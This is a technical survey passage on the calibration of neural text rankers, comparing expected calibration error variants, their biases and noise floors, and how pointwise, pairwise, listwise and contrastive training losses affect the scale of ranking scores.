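The 2021 study by Penha and Hauff was the first devoted to the calibration of neural rankers. They trained and tested BERT on three conversation datasets:

- MANtIS, with 1.3 million pairs of a conversation and a candidate reply, from 14 question-and-answer sites of the Stack Exchange network
- MSDialog, with 246,000 pairs from a Microsoft support forum
- UDC-DSTC8, with 184,000 pairs from chats about the Ubuntu operating system

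They trained BERT for one pass over each dataset, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect replies. They chose the incorrect replies with BM25, so these shared words with the conversation. The loss was cross-entropy, which is the same as log loss. To measure calibration, they used ten bins and again took equal numbers of correct and incorrect replies.

They then changed the test data in two ways. In one set of tests, a model trained on one dataset scored replies from another. In the other, the incorrect replies were chosen at random or retrieved with an embedding model, Sentence-BERT, instead of with BM25. The table gives the ECE for every combination.

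| Trained on | Tested on MANtIS | Tested on MSDialog | Tested on UDC-DSTC8 | Random incorrect replies | Incorrect replies from Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANtIS | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| MSDialog | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| UDC-DSTC8 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.045 |

Penha and Hauff report that BERT's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.002 and 0.006 when the test data matched the training data. It was 4.6 times higher on average when the model was tested on a different dataset, and 7.9 times higher when the incorrect replies were of a different kind from those in training. They concluded that BERT is well calibrated under the conditions it was trained in, but that its calibration is not robust when those conditions change.

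The published text gives the average ECE on matched data as 0.036, but the decimal point must be misplaced. The three values in the table average about 0.0037, and only a figure near that fits the reported ratios. If the average were 0.036, an error 4.6 times as large would be about 0.17, but the highest value across datasets is 0.028.

The ratios exaggerate the deterioration. The largest error in the table is only 0.05, about a sixth of the lowest that Zhuang and colleagues found for a cross-encoder on DL21. The two studies differ in task, models and training, and Penha and Hauff's test data was balanced, which made small errors easier to achieve. When half the pairs are relevant, a ranker that assigns 0.5 to every pair has an ECE of zero. When Penha and Hauff added more non-relevant candidates, the curves moved away from the diagonal.

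Ranking quality fell much more sharply than calibration. On matched data, the model trained on UDC-DSTC8 put the correct reply first among ten candidates 83% of the time. That rate fell to 32% with random incorrect replies and to 18% with replies from Sentence-BERT, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The ECE stayed at or below 0.05 throughout. Ensembles and a related method that averages several predictions both reduced the error on average.

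### Different quantities called ECE

Penha and Hauff compared the predicted probability that a reply is relevant with the share of replies that were relevant. Other papers apply the same formula to different events, so their results are not comparable.

Guo and colleagues mostly studied classifiers with many classes, and they define the prediction as the model's confidence in the class it chose. Under this definition, a ranker's relevance probability of 0.05 becomes 95% confidence that the document is non-relevant. In the worked example, the 100 pairs in the lowest bin would then join the 30 in the highest. Their mean confidence would be 0.95, and the ranker would be correct on 118 of the 130, or 91%. The two middle bins would also merge, with a mean confidence of 0.67 and 63% correct. The ECE would drop from 0.1325 to 0.0425 for the same predictions, because the ranker's high relevance probabilities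 are too high and its low ones are not low enough, and these errors partly cancel when the bins merge.

*DecisionRank* (2026), which trains decision models as rerankers, computes ECE over pairs of documents with different relevance grades. The model assigns a probability to its preference for one document over the other, and the ECE compares this probability with how often the preference is correct. The trained models had a lower ECE than their generative teacher models, even though their training had no calibration objective. But this ECE only assesses the model's confidence in the order of two documents. If the preference depends only on the difference between their logits, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the ECE unchanged.

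A third version uses only the five highest-scoring documents for each query. Tam, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning Makes Generalized and Calibrated Neural Text Retrievers*, apply a softmax to the five scores so that they add up to 1. This turns the task into a choice among five classes, and the ECE compares confidence in a choice with its accuracy. The method can therefore evaluate embedding models, whose scores are not probabilities.

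Tam and colleagues used ECE to compare two ways of training the same embedding model, one that updates all the parameters and one that updates only 0.1% of them. With either method, the top twenty passages contained an answer for 80.6% of questions on average in the training domains. On the Touché collection, the ECE was 0.141 with full training and 0.084 with the lighter method. On TREC-COVID, the lighter method was worse, at 0.304 against 0.164, which the researchers attribute to the collection having only 50 queries.

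The softmax discards the overall level of the scores. Logits of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 0.64, 0.23, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01. Logits of −2, −3, −4, −5 and −6 give the same five values, although the sigmoid of the top logit is 0.98 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. This version of ECE therefore cannot detect that a ranker's logits are too high by the same amount on every document.

### Calibration of Ericsson's trouble-report search

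Javdan and colleagues used the top-five method to evaluate CREST, which combines separate models for different parts of a fault report. Both they and Tam and colleagues credit the method to Penha and Hauff, but the formula in Penha and Hauff's 2021 paper treats every pair separately and doesn't involve choosing among five.

The test set had 1,000 fault reports, and the documents were the accepted solutions to earlier faults. Each of CREST's four models received the fault's headline and description plus one other field. The baseline was a single model trained without this specialisation. All of them learned from a hinge loss, which rewards scoring the right solution above a wrong one and has no target probability.

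| Model | ECE, first search step | ECE, reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of the fault | 0.0287 | 0.0186 |
| Frequency | 0.0308 | 0.0197 |
| Conditions | 0.0304 | 0.0213 |
| Steps to reproduce | 0.0344 | 0.0199 |
| CREST (all four combined) | 0.0249 | 0.0175 |
| Single model | 0.0345 | 0.0254 |

CREST's error was 28% lower than the single model's in the first step and 31% lower in reranking. Its curves were also closer to the diagonal. The differences in error are less than 0.01 in absolute terms, though, and with 1,000 reports they could be partly due to chance.

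Javdan and colleagues attribute the improvement to specialisation, but the scale of the combined scores could also contribute. The researchers tuned the weights in CREST's sum, each between 0 and 1, with a hinge loss and chose the final version by ranking quality. Doubling all the scores would leave the ranking unchanged, but in the example with logits from 4 to 0 it would raise the top softmax value from 0.64 to 0.86. Changing only the size of the weights can therefore improve or worsen a system's calibration by this measure.

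Javdan and colleagues conclude that engineers can read the scores as reliable probabilities and set thresholds on them. The test doesn't support this because it evaluated the softmax values, not the relevance scores. The correct solution was among the top five after reranking for 70% of reports with CREST and 64% with the single model. For the remaining reports, the softmax still assigns a total probability of 1 to five wrong solutions. An engineer deciding whether any past solution fits a new fault would need the probability that each one is relevant, checked on individual pairs of reports and solutions.

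## Where calibration error misleads for rankings, and what else can be measured

Computing the ECE on individual query-document pairs avoids the problem with CREST's softmax values. But the ECE can be low even when errors are large for the documents that users see. It also depends on how many documents each bin holds and which documents have labels.

### Easy non-relevant documents

Most candidates for a query are usually non-relevant, and many are easy to recognise as such. Suppose a researcher adds 1,800 easy non-relevant pairs to the 200 pairs in the four-bin example, and the ranker gives each a probability of 0.01, which puts them all in the lowest bin.

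| Bin | Pairs | Mean prediction | Relevant pairs | Observed share | Gap | Gap × share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 1,900 | 0.012 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0105 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 40 | 0.35 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0030 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 30 | 0.70 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.0045 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 30 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.0043 |

The ECE falls from 0.133 to 0.022, but the 100 pairs in the three upper bins still have an average gap of 0.235. A developer who drops every document below 0.25 therefore gains nothing from the lower ECE. Taking more candidates per query can also lower the ECE without improving the upper bins, since the extra candidates are mostly easy. One remedy is to compute the ECE only for pairs above a stated probability.

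Differences in base rate also make it hard to compare ECE across datasets. Yan and colleagues trained rankers on two public web-search datasets, Web30K and Istella, and in one set of tests counted every document above the lowest grade as relevant. That made 48.6% of the documents relevant in Web30K but only 3.7% in Istella. A useless ranker that gave every document a probability of 0 would have an ECE equal to the base rate, about 0.49 on Web30K and 0.04 on Istella. A ranker trained with log loss had an ECE of 0.114 on Web30K and 0.018 on Istella. Its ECE was about six times as high on Web30K, but that was only about a quarter of the useless ranker's ECE, compared with about half on Istella.

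### Giving every grade the same weight

Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Explain then Rank*, met the same problem when predicting relevance grades. In their TREC data, 58% of the passages had grade 0, 22% grade 1, 14% grade 2 and 6% grade 3, so a model could achieve a low error by keeping its scores near the bottom of the scale. They propose a class-balanced ECE, which is the average of the errors for the individual grades:

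CB-ECE = (1/C) Σ ECE_c

C is the number of grades, and ECE_c is the ECE over the pairs whose true grade is c. The rare grade 3 therefore counts as much as grade 0. In one comparison, a model with scores crowded at the low end had a slightly better ECE than a model that used more of the scale (0.123 against 0.134), but a worse class-balanced ECE (1.137 against 1.084).

This measure loses the comparison between prediction and frequency, because all the pairs in a group have the same label. With binary labels, it reduces to

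CB-ECE = ½ [(1 − mean p of relevant pairs) + mean p of non-relevant pairs]

Adding 0.1 to every probability doesn't change CB-ECE as long as none then exceeds 1, so the measure can't detect uniform overprediction. It also gives overconfident probabilities better scores. Ranker B in the table of invented rankers is perfectly calibrated, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.05, but its CB-ECE is 0.219. Replacing these probabilities with 1 and 0 would improve CB-ECE to 0.125 but worsen ordinary ECE from 0 to 0.08.

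A constant prediction can also have a low CB-ECE. A model that gave every TREC passage a score of 1.5 would miss the four grades by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, for a CB-ECE of 1.0. Only two of the eight methods that Yu and colleagues compared had a lower CB-ECE, and both were versions of their own method, in which the ranker reads explanations written by a language model. Their other dataset, NTCIR, has five grades, and a constant score of 2 would have a CB-ECE of 1.2 there, lower than all eight methods. The constant with the lowest ordinary ECE is instead the mean grade.

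The two measures can therefore disagree widely. On TREC, one version of Yu and colleagues' method had the better CB-ECE (0.862 against 0.996) but a much worse ECE (0.428 against 0.067). They acknowledge that both measures leave out information that matters for ranking.

### The error of a perfectly calibrated ranker

Even a perfectly calibrated ranker has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. Suppose a bin holds 12 documents, each with a predicted and true probability of 0.5. On average six of them are relevant, but five or seven are almost as likely. The ECE uses absolute gaps, so a chance surplus in one bin can't cancel a chance shortage in another. For n documents with true probability p, the average gap due to chance is roughly

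0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

or about 0.115 for this bin.

Bins of this size occur in practice. Yan and colleagues computed the ECE separately for each query, using ten bins with equal numbers of documents, and then averaged over queries. Web30K has about 119 documents per query, so each bin holds about 12. Their paper doesn't estimate the error due to chance, but the formula gives a rough ECE for a perfectly calibrated ranker of 0.115 if every document had a true probability of 0.5, and 0.09 if the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging over thousands of queries doesn't remove this error, because it is positive for every query.

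The lowest ECE that Yan and colleagues report on Web30K for this task is 0.114, so that ranker may be close to perfectly calibrated. The highest, 0.543, is far too large to be noise. Differences near the noise floor are hard to interpret because chance errors partly mask real ones. For example, if every true probability were 0.5, a ranker that always predicted 0.6 would have a measured ECE of only about 0.14, compared with 0.115 for a perfect ranker.

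Pooling queries before binning reduces the noise. Ten equal-size bins would each hold about 279 of DL21's 2,786 judged pairs, and a perfectly calibrated ranker would have an ECE of at most 0.024 if the pairs were independent. Zhuang and colleagues found much larger errors for cross-encoders, from 0.29 to 0.50. However, passages for the same query are not independent, since a misread query can distort all their scores. When testing differences between models, Zhuang and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole queries 10,000 times.

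Researchers can estimate the noise floor for any test set by simulation. They draw a random label for each pair from the ranker's predicted probability, then compute the ECE with these labels. The ranker is perfectly calibrated for the simulated labels, so the average ECE over many repetitions is the error to expect from chance.

### Errors that bins hide

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. Suppose a bin from 0.50 to 0.75 contains 100 pairs predicted at 0.55, of which 75 are relevant, and 100 predicted at 0.70, of which 50 are relevant. Both predictions are off by 0.20. But the mean prediction and the observed share of relevant pairs are both 0.625, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

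*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) analyses both problems for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. With unlimited data, the binned value can never exceed the true value, but it can be far too low. With limited data, chance pushes it up. For a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this upward bias is about K / (6n) with K equal-width bins and n observations. One rule the paper tests sets K to the cube root of n, which would mean five bins for the 119 documents of a Web30K query and 14 for the pairs in DL21.

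No choice of bins can guarantee an accurate estimate without further assumptions. The true ECE depends on how often pairs are relevant at each exact prediction, and a ranker whose scores have many decimals may produce each value only once. Suppose all the predictions are very close to 0.5 and half the pairs are relevant. If each pair has an even chance of being relevant, the squared ECE is zero. If pairs at some exact values are always relevant and pairs at the others never are, in a pattern too fine for the sample to reveal, the squared ECE is 0.25. The data look the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them.

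Chatterjee and Barber give the general form of this result. If the predictions can take any value in some interval around c, the expected value of any estimator is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2 for some distribution of the data, however large the sample. The usual solution is to assume that the share of relevant pairs changes gradually with the prediction, which is plausible for most rankers. The result doesn't apply to Jev, whose probabilities have only two decimals and so take at most 101 values. A large enough sample would allow each value to be compared directly with the share of relevant pairs among those given that value.

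### Comparing neighbouring predictions

Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, which needs no bins. It sorts the pairs by predicted probability and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (y_i − p_i)(y_{i+1} − p_{i+1})

Here y is the 0/1 label, p is the prediction, and the error is y − p. Neighbours have almost the same prediction, so they should have almost the same true probability. If the predictions are accurate, the errors are independent and average zero, so the products of neighbours' errors also average zero. If the predictions are all 0.70 but only half the query-document pairs are relevant, each error is +0.3 or −0.7 with equal chance. The four equally likely products are 0.09, −0.21, −0.21 and 0.49. Their average is 0.04, the square of the 0.20 gap between the predicted and true probabilities.

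Because the products can be negative, chance errors cancel instead of adding up. A sample value can fall slightly below zero, but the expected value is always between zero and the true squared ECE. With at least four observations, the expected value is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. It can still be too low if the true gap fluctuates quickly from one prediction to the next.

Chatterjee and Barber tested RankECE on simulated data and on four published sentiment classifiers, with samples of 100 to 10,000 product reviews. They used a bias-corrected estimate from 50,000 reviews as the reference value. RankECE was closer to this value overall than the binned estimates were. Ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers but gave inconsistent results for the other two, and using one bin per 20 reviews persistently overestimated the error.

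They also derive a test for perfect calibration. With 2,786 independent pairs and evenly spread predictions, the test would reject calibration at the 5% level if rankECE exceeded about 0.006, which corresponds to a gap of 0.075 on every pair. But rankECE doesn't solve the imbalance problem, because adding the 1,800 easy pairs to the four-bin example would reduce it by a factor of about ten.

### Calibration of preferences between documents

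One can also check a ranker's preferences between documents instead of its relevance probabilities. Cohen, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Relevance Scores are Equal*, argue that ECE does not suit rankers, because their scores have no common scale across queries and training works best when it compares documents. A softmax over all the candidates' scores would put them between 0 and 1, but each document's share would shrink as the list grew. If all the scores were equal, each document would get 0.5 in a list of two and 0.1 in a list of ten.

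The objection is sound for a ranker that only sorts. But a developer who applies one threshold to all queries needs a measure that accounts for differences in scale between them.

Cohen and colleagues propose the expected ranking calibration error (ERCE), which compares a relevant with a non-relevant document for the same query:

ERCE = Σ (|B_m| / n) |mean P(D_i > D_j) − share of pairs in which D_i belongs above D_j|

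B_m is a bin of document pairs, and P(D_i > D_j) is the ranker's probability that document i belongs above document j. For an ordinary ranker, this probability is a softmax over the two scores, which equals σ(s_i − s_j). Cohen and colleagues used ten bins of equal size.

The study compared three ordinary rankers with versions that also estimate uncertainty. These versions score each document 150 times, using dropout to randomly switch off parts of the network's last layers each time. Two of the rankers were small BERT models, with two and four layers, and the third was Conv-KNRM, an older network that uses hand-crafted similarity functions. All were trained on MS MARCO.

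| Ranker | DL19, ordinary | DL19, dropout | Robust04, ordinary | Robust04, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, two layers | 0.703 | 0.465 | 0.493 | 0.396 |
| BERT, four layers | 0.700 | 0.507 | 0.477 | 0.395 |
| Conv-KNRM | 0.519 | 0.452 | 0.256 | 0.264 |

Cohen and colleagues describe the dropout versions as about 30% better calibrated. That is accurate for the two BERT models on DL19, but on Robust04 the improvement was 17% to 20%, and Conv-KNRM's calibration became slightly worse.

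The errors on DL19 are puzzlingly large. If the ranker's preferences in a bin are mostly correct, the probability and the observed share lie on the same side of 0.5, so the gap cannot exceed 0.5. An average of 0.70 would require many bins in which most preferences are wrong. Yet the BERT models put a relevant passage at or near the top for most DL19 queries, with a mean reciprocal rank above 0.9 (1 means a relevant passage always ranks first). The published values may therefore not have been calculated with the published formula.

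*DecisionRank* uses a similar measure but includes any pair of documents with different grades. It groups the pairs by the difference between the two documents' logits, in steps of 0.5 up to 8, with one more bin for larger differences. For Jev, it treats the two documents' grades as independent and adds up the probabilities of every combination in which one document has the higher grade. It splits the probability of a tie equally between the two documents.

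The trained rankers' advantage over their teachers held on both TREC and BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning. The rankers were smaller, with 4 or 8 billion parameters compared with the teachers' 27 or 31 billion. They also preferred the correct document more often than the teachers did. On BRIGHT, the 8-billion-parameter rankers had about the same pairwise ECE as Jev and a lower pairwise ECE than two other open rerankers.

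The study used no separate calibration objective, but its training loss includes the term log(1 + e^(s_j − s_i)) for each pair in which the teacher prefers document i. This term is the log loss of the preference probability σ(s_i − s_j), which the pairwise ECE also evaluates. Training therefore targeted these probabilities, though with labels from the teacher instead of human assessors.

Pairwise measures also have an imbalance problem. A query with 5 relevant and 95 non-relevant candidates produces 475 comparisons, and one with 30 and 70 produces 2,100. *DecisionRank* pools the comparisons from all queries, so the query with more relevant documents counts over four times as much. Predictions for comparisons with easily recognized non-relevant documents have high confidence and are nearly always correct, so they can lower the average error even if predictions for difficult comparisons don't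 improve.

### Whether anything is relevant

Good pairwise calibration does not show whether any document is relevant, because it depends on the differences between logits and not on their overall level. If a query has no relevant documents and all its candidates have the same grade, the evaluation leaves it out because it has no pairs with different grades to compare.

Dinzinger and colleagues' count test checks whether a query's scores are too high or too low overall. It adds up the probabilities of the query's judged passages and compares the sum with the number that are relevant, so it can detect a constant added to every logit of one query. They report the average error in passages. As a baseline, always guessing a collection's median number of relevant passages gives an average error of 8.6.

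This test also shows some error for a perfectly calibrated ranker. DL21 has about 53 judged passages per query, so if p(1 − p) averaged 0.15 and the labels were independent, the ranker's predicted number of relevant passages would be off by about two. Errors within a query can also cancel. A ranker that scored every passage with the query's share of relevant passages would have no error on this test but couldn't rank the passages.

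Dinzinger and colleagues also test how well a ranker's probabilities work for deciding which candidates to keep. They keep every candidate with a probability of at least 0.5, calculate F1, and compare it with the best F1 that any threshold would have given on that collection. The difference, which they call regret, is the F1 lost by treating the ranker's scores as probabilities. Regret is easier than ECE to interpret for a developer who wants to filter passages, but it tests the scale only at 0.5.

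### Missing, selected and disputed labels

All these measures rely on the human labels being correct and representative. Counting DL21's unjudged BM25 candidates as non-relevant would almost halve the observed share of relevant passages, for example from 40% to 21%. Both Dinzinger et al. and Zhuang et al. leave unjudged passages out of the ECE. *DecisionRank* gives them grade 0, so a ranker's measured accuracy falls when it correctly ranks an unjudged relevant passage above one with a low positive grade.

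Leaving out unjudged passages can also distort the result. Assessors mostly judge passages that the participating systems ranked highly, so relevant passages are probably more common among the judged ones than in the full candidate list. This doesn't affect the reliability curve if judged and unjudged passages with the same score are equally likely to be relevant. If the unjudged ones are less likely to be relevant, a ranker that overpredicts on judged passages overpredicts even more on the full list.

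The problem is greater for rankers that favour different passages than the systems that took part in TREC did. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) examined zerank-2, a reranker trained on the preferences of several language models. On DL19 and DL20, 8.9% of the passages in its top ten were unjudged, compared with 3.7% to 5.4% for nine systems of other types that TREC's labels placed above it. Removing unjudged passages moved zerank-2 from 14th to 9th among 18 systems on DL19 and from 9th to 5th on DL20. When measuring calibration, counting unjudged passages as non-relevant could lower the observed share of relevant passages in its top ten by up to 8.9 percentage points.

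Changing the grade threshold can also set a minimum for the error. In Yu and colleagues' TREC data, 20% of the passages have at least grade 2 and 42% have at least grade 1. A ranker perfectly calibrated for grade 2 or higher predicts 0.20 on average. If grade 1 also counts as relevant, its ECE is at least 0.22, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between the average prediction and the base rate.

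Assessors also disagree. Suppose a ranker correctly estimates the probability that a panel of experts would judge a passage relevant, but the test labels come from a single assessor who differs from the panel on 10% of passages, chosen at random. The assessor marks as relevant 86% of the passages predicted at 0.95 and 14% of those predicted at 0.05. The curve becomes flatter and the ranker looks overconfident, with an error of 0.09 at both ends.

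Whether this counts as the ranker's error depends on whose relevance judgments it is supposed to predict. In some collections, the grades reflect disagreement between annotators. In NTCIR, for example, grade 3 means that one annotator chose "highly relevant" and another chose "relevant".

### Comparing ECE values between studies

The studies in the table differ in what they predict and in how they calculate the average.

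| Study | Predicted event | Bins | Averaging | Unjudged documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues (TREC) | passage has grade 2 or higher | 10 | all queries together | left out |
| Dinzinger and colleagues | passage has grade 2 or higher | 15, equal width | all queries together | left out |
| Yan and colleagues (binary task) | document has grade 1 or higher | 10, equal size | each query separately | none |
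| *DecisionRank* | preferred document has the higher grade | 17, by logit difference | all queries together | grade 0 |

For its ECE to be comparable with another, a study needs to state:

- the event that the probability refers to, including the lowest grade that counts as relevant
- how it converted scores to probabilities
- where the candidates came from, how many there were per query, and what happened to the unjudged ones
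- the number of queries and pairs, and the share of pairs that are relevant
- the number and type of bins, and whether it pooled the queries
- the ECE that a perfectly calibrated ranker would have on the same data.

The lowest ECE Yan and colleagues found on Web30K was 0.114, and the lowest Zhuang and colleagues found for a cross-encoder on DL21 was 0.291. Both studies used ten bins but differed in the grade threshold, the averaging and the base rate, so we can't tell from these numbers alone which ranker is better calibrated.

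## Training losses that fix only the differences between scores

A neural ranker learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the training labels. Some losses compare each score with its own label, while others compare a query's scores only with each other. The second kind usually produces better rankings but doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

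Take one query whose documents have scores s_i and labels y_i (1 for relevant, 0 for non-relevant). The pointwise logistic loss is the log loss, summed over the documents:

logistic loss = −Σ [y_i ln σ(s_i) + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − σ(s_i))]

The loss compares each score with its own label. If the network cannot distinguish certain query-document pairs in the training data and 30% of them are relevant, the loss is lowest when σ(s_i) is 0.30 for all of them.

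The pairwise RankNet loss adds up a term for every pair in which document i has a higher label than document j:

RankNet loss = −Σ ln σ(s_i − s_j)

The listwise softmax loss turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and it is low when the relevant documents have large shares:

softmax loss = −Σ y_i ln [e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(s_i) turns the fraction into 1 / Σ_j e^(s_j − s_i). The softmax loss therefore depends only on differences between scores, as the RankNet loss does. The table shows the effect of adding 5 to every score of a query with three documents, of which only the first is relevant.

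| | Scores 2, 0, −1 | Scores 7, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid of the scores | 0.88, 0.50, 0.27 | 0.999, 0.993, 0.982 |
| Logistic loss | 1.13 | 9.03 |
| RankNet loss | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Softmax loss | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Unlike the logistic loss, some training losses stay the same when a constant is added to every score. Yan and colleagues call these losses translation-invariant and show that none of them can force a ranker to be calibrated. If a set of scores minimises such a loss, the same scores plus 5 also minimise it, and a fixed conversion to probabilities, such as the sigmoid, can be right for at most one of the two sets. Their list of such losses includes ApproxNDCG, a smooth approximation of nDCG.

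The constant can differ from query to query because the loss treats each query separately. A ranker could score every document 5 too high for one query and 2 too low for the next without increasing the loss.

### What the scores converge to

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, each of the three losses has a known best solution. Let P_i be the true probability that document i is relevant. The logistic loss is lowest when s_i = ln[P_i / (1 − P_i)], so the sigmoid recovers P_i exactly. For RankNet with independent labels, the best scores are the same except for an unknown constant per query. The softmax loss is lowest when each document's share equals P_i / Σ P_j, which requires

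s_i = ln P_i + constant

These scores are logarithms of probabilities, not of odds, so the sigmoid is the wrong conversion even with the best possible constant. The table applies the sigmoid to the four documents from the earlier examples. The last column uses a constant of 0.92, which makes the first document's probability correct.

| True probability | Best logistic score | ln P | σ(ln P) | σ(ln P + 0.92) |
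|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.51 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | −0.85 | −1.20 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −2.30 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | −3.89 | −3.91 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

For improbable documents, log-odds and log-probability are almost the same, and the choice of conversion hardly matters. For probable ones it matters a lot.

A hinge loss, such as the one behind the Ericsson system CREST, preserves even less information. For a relevant document i and a non-relevant document j it is

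hinge loss = max(0, m − (s_i − s_j))

where m is a chosen margin. The loss is zero once the gap reaches m. Suppose document i is the better one in 55% of otherwise identical training cases. The average loss is then lowest at a gap of exactly m, and it would be lowest at the same gap if document i were better in 95% of them. The size of the gap therefore says nothing about how certain the preference is.

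Many small rankers are trained by distillation, meaning they learn from a larger teacher model instead of from labels. Whether the student's scores have a meaningful scale again depends on the loss. Some losses compare the gap between two student scores with the gap between the teacher's scores, or compare the two models' softmax probabilities. As with *DecisionRank*'s pairwise loss, adding a constant to all the student's scores for a query doesn't change these losses, so training doesn't fix the level of the scores. If the loss compares the scores one by one, the student learns the teacher's level, along with any miscalibration.

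### What contrastive training teaches a retriever

Embedding models are usually trained with InfoNCE, a form of the softmax loss. Each training list contains one document relevant to the query and several negatives. If the negatives are random draws from the collection, one can derive the scores that minimise the loss.

Let p(d) be the chance of drawing document d from the collection, and p(d | q, relevant) the chance of drawing it from the documents relevant to query q. Someone who sees the shuffled list and has to guess which document is the relevant one should, by Bayes' rule, give document i the probability

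r_i / Σ_j r_j, where r_i = p(d_i | q, relevant) / p(d_i)

InfoNCE is the log loss of this guess, with e^(s_i) in place of r_i. It is lowest when e^(s_i) is proportional to r_i. Any factor that multiplies all the values for one query cancels out of the fraction, so the best score is

s(q, d) = ln [p(d | q, relevant) / p(d)] + c(q)

where c(q) can be any number that depends only on the query. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove the general form of this result: InfoNCE learns the ratio of the two distributions only up to an arbitrary factor. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) deals with the same freedom by assuming that no two settings of the model differ only by such a c(q).

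Bayes' rule also gives

p(d | q, relevant) = P(relevant | q, d) p(d) / P(relevant | q)

and substituting this into the score removes p(d):

s(q, d) = ln P(relevant | q, d) − ln P(relevant | q) + c(q)

The first term is the logarithm of the probability of relevance, which is what a user would want. The second contains the query's base rate, the chance that a random document from the collection is relevant to the query. Since c(q) is arbitrary, it absorbs the base rate, and the score doesn't reliably indicate how many relevant documents the query has.

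Suppose a collection has 8.8 million passages, and one query has 20 relevant passages while another has 2,000. A passage with a 60% chance of being relevant has a score of 12.5 for the first query and 7.9 for the second, if c(q) is zero for both. The sigmoid turns both into more than 0.999. The correct conversion is

P(relevant | q, d) = P(relevant | q) × e^(s − c(q))

which uses an exponential instead of a sigmoid and requires two quantities that nobody knows for a new query. In practice developers also choose negatives in other ways, which changes p(d) and with it the meaning of the score.

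Ryu and colleagues propose removing c(q) by adding training lists that contain only negatives and an extra answer meaning "none of these". Its probability is ν / (ν + Σ r_j), where ν is a fixed positive number. Raising all the scores now lowers the probability of "none", so the loss depends on their overall level, and the score that minimizes it has c(q) = 0. The score still omits the base rate, and the two scores of 12.5 and 7.9 would remain different. The change made estimates of mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, much more accurate. It did not improve performance on the tasks people normally train such representations for, so developers who judge a model by those tasks have little reason to adopt it.

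The ratio also reflects any trait that is more common among the training positives than among the negatives, whether or not it relates to the query. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found that passages marked relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection, and that text written by language models is too. When they fine-tuned three retrievers on MS MARCO, all three shifted towards machine-written passages. Contriever's preference, for example, fell from 0.280 to 0.012 on MS MARCO, on a scale from 1 (only human-written passages in the top five) to −1 (only machine-written ones). If such a trait raises a passage's score without making assessors more likely to call it relevant, the error affects the order of the passages as well as the level of their scores.

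### Temperature

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so embedding models divide it by a small number τ, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The scaled score cos(q, d) / τ then approaches the log ratio. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that match images with text, derives the same relation for captions, with the score at the optimum being a linear function of the log ratio.

The temperature τ determines the ratio of probabilities that a difference in cosine implies. With τ = 0.05, a document with a cosine of 0.8 has a logit 2 higher than one with a cosine of 0.7, so its probability of relevance should be about 7 times as high. With τ = 0.01, the logit difference is 10 and the ratio is about 22,000. A user who sees only the cosines cannot tell which ratio applies. Knowing τ would let the user recover the logit differences, but not c(q).

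### Scores that drift during training

Yan and colleagues also argue that the free constant keeps moving during training. Each training step adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of queries, which also changes the scores for all other queries. With the logistic loss, a later batch pulls a score back if it has moved too far from its label. With a translation-invariant loss, the pulls on one query's scores always add up to zero, so no batch corrects their average. Deep networks respond nonlinearly to weight changes, so the side effects of successive batches need not cancel out, and the average can keep moving in one direction.

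The paper formally states that the scores diverge without limit, but its proof shows only that a steady shift is compatible with a loss that has stopped falling. The proof then concludes that a shift will occur in most practical situations. The experiments give better support. In a run of 100,000 training steps on the Istella dataset, the average score's movement was on the order of 10 with RankNet, 1,000 with softmax and 10,000 with ApproxNDCG.

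Drift can eventually damage the ranking too. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10 million are one unit apart, so two documents whose scores should differ by 0.3 may end up tied. Yan and colleagues penalised large weights to keep the scores small, but the penalty alone did not calibrate the scores and could make the ranking worse.

### Softmax and logistic loss on the same network

Yan and colleagues trained the same network with each loss to isolate the loss's effect. The network had three hidden layers, and its inputs were numerical features of each query-document pair (136 in Web30K and 220 in Istella) rather than the text. For the calibration test, they reduced the five relevance grades to binary labels.

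| Dataset | Loss | nDCG@10 | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web30K | Logistic | 0.4566 | 0.5864 | 0.1136 |
| Web30K | Softmax | 0.5002 | 2.6648 | 0.5432 |
| Istella | Logistic | 0.6379 | 0.0600 | 0.0175 |
| Istella | Softmax | 0.6978 | 2.5206 | 0.5962 |

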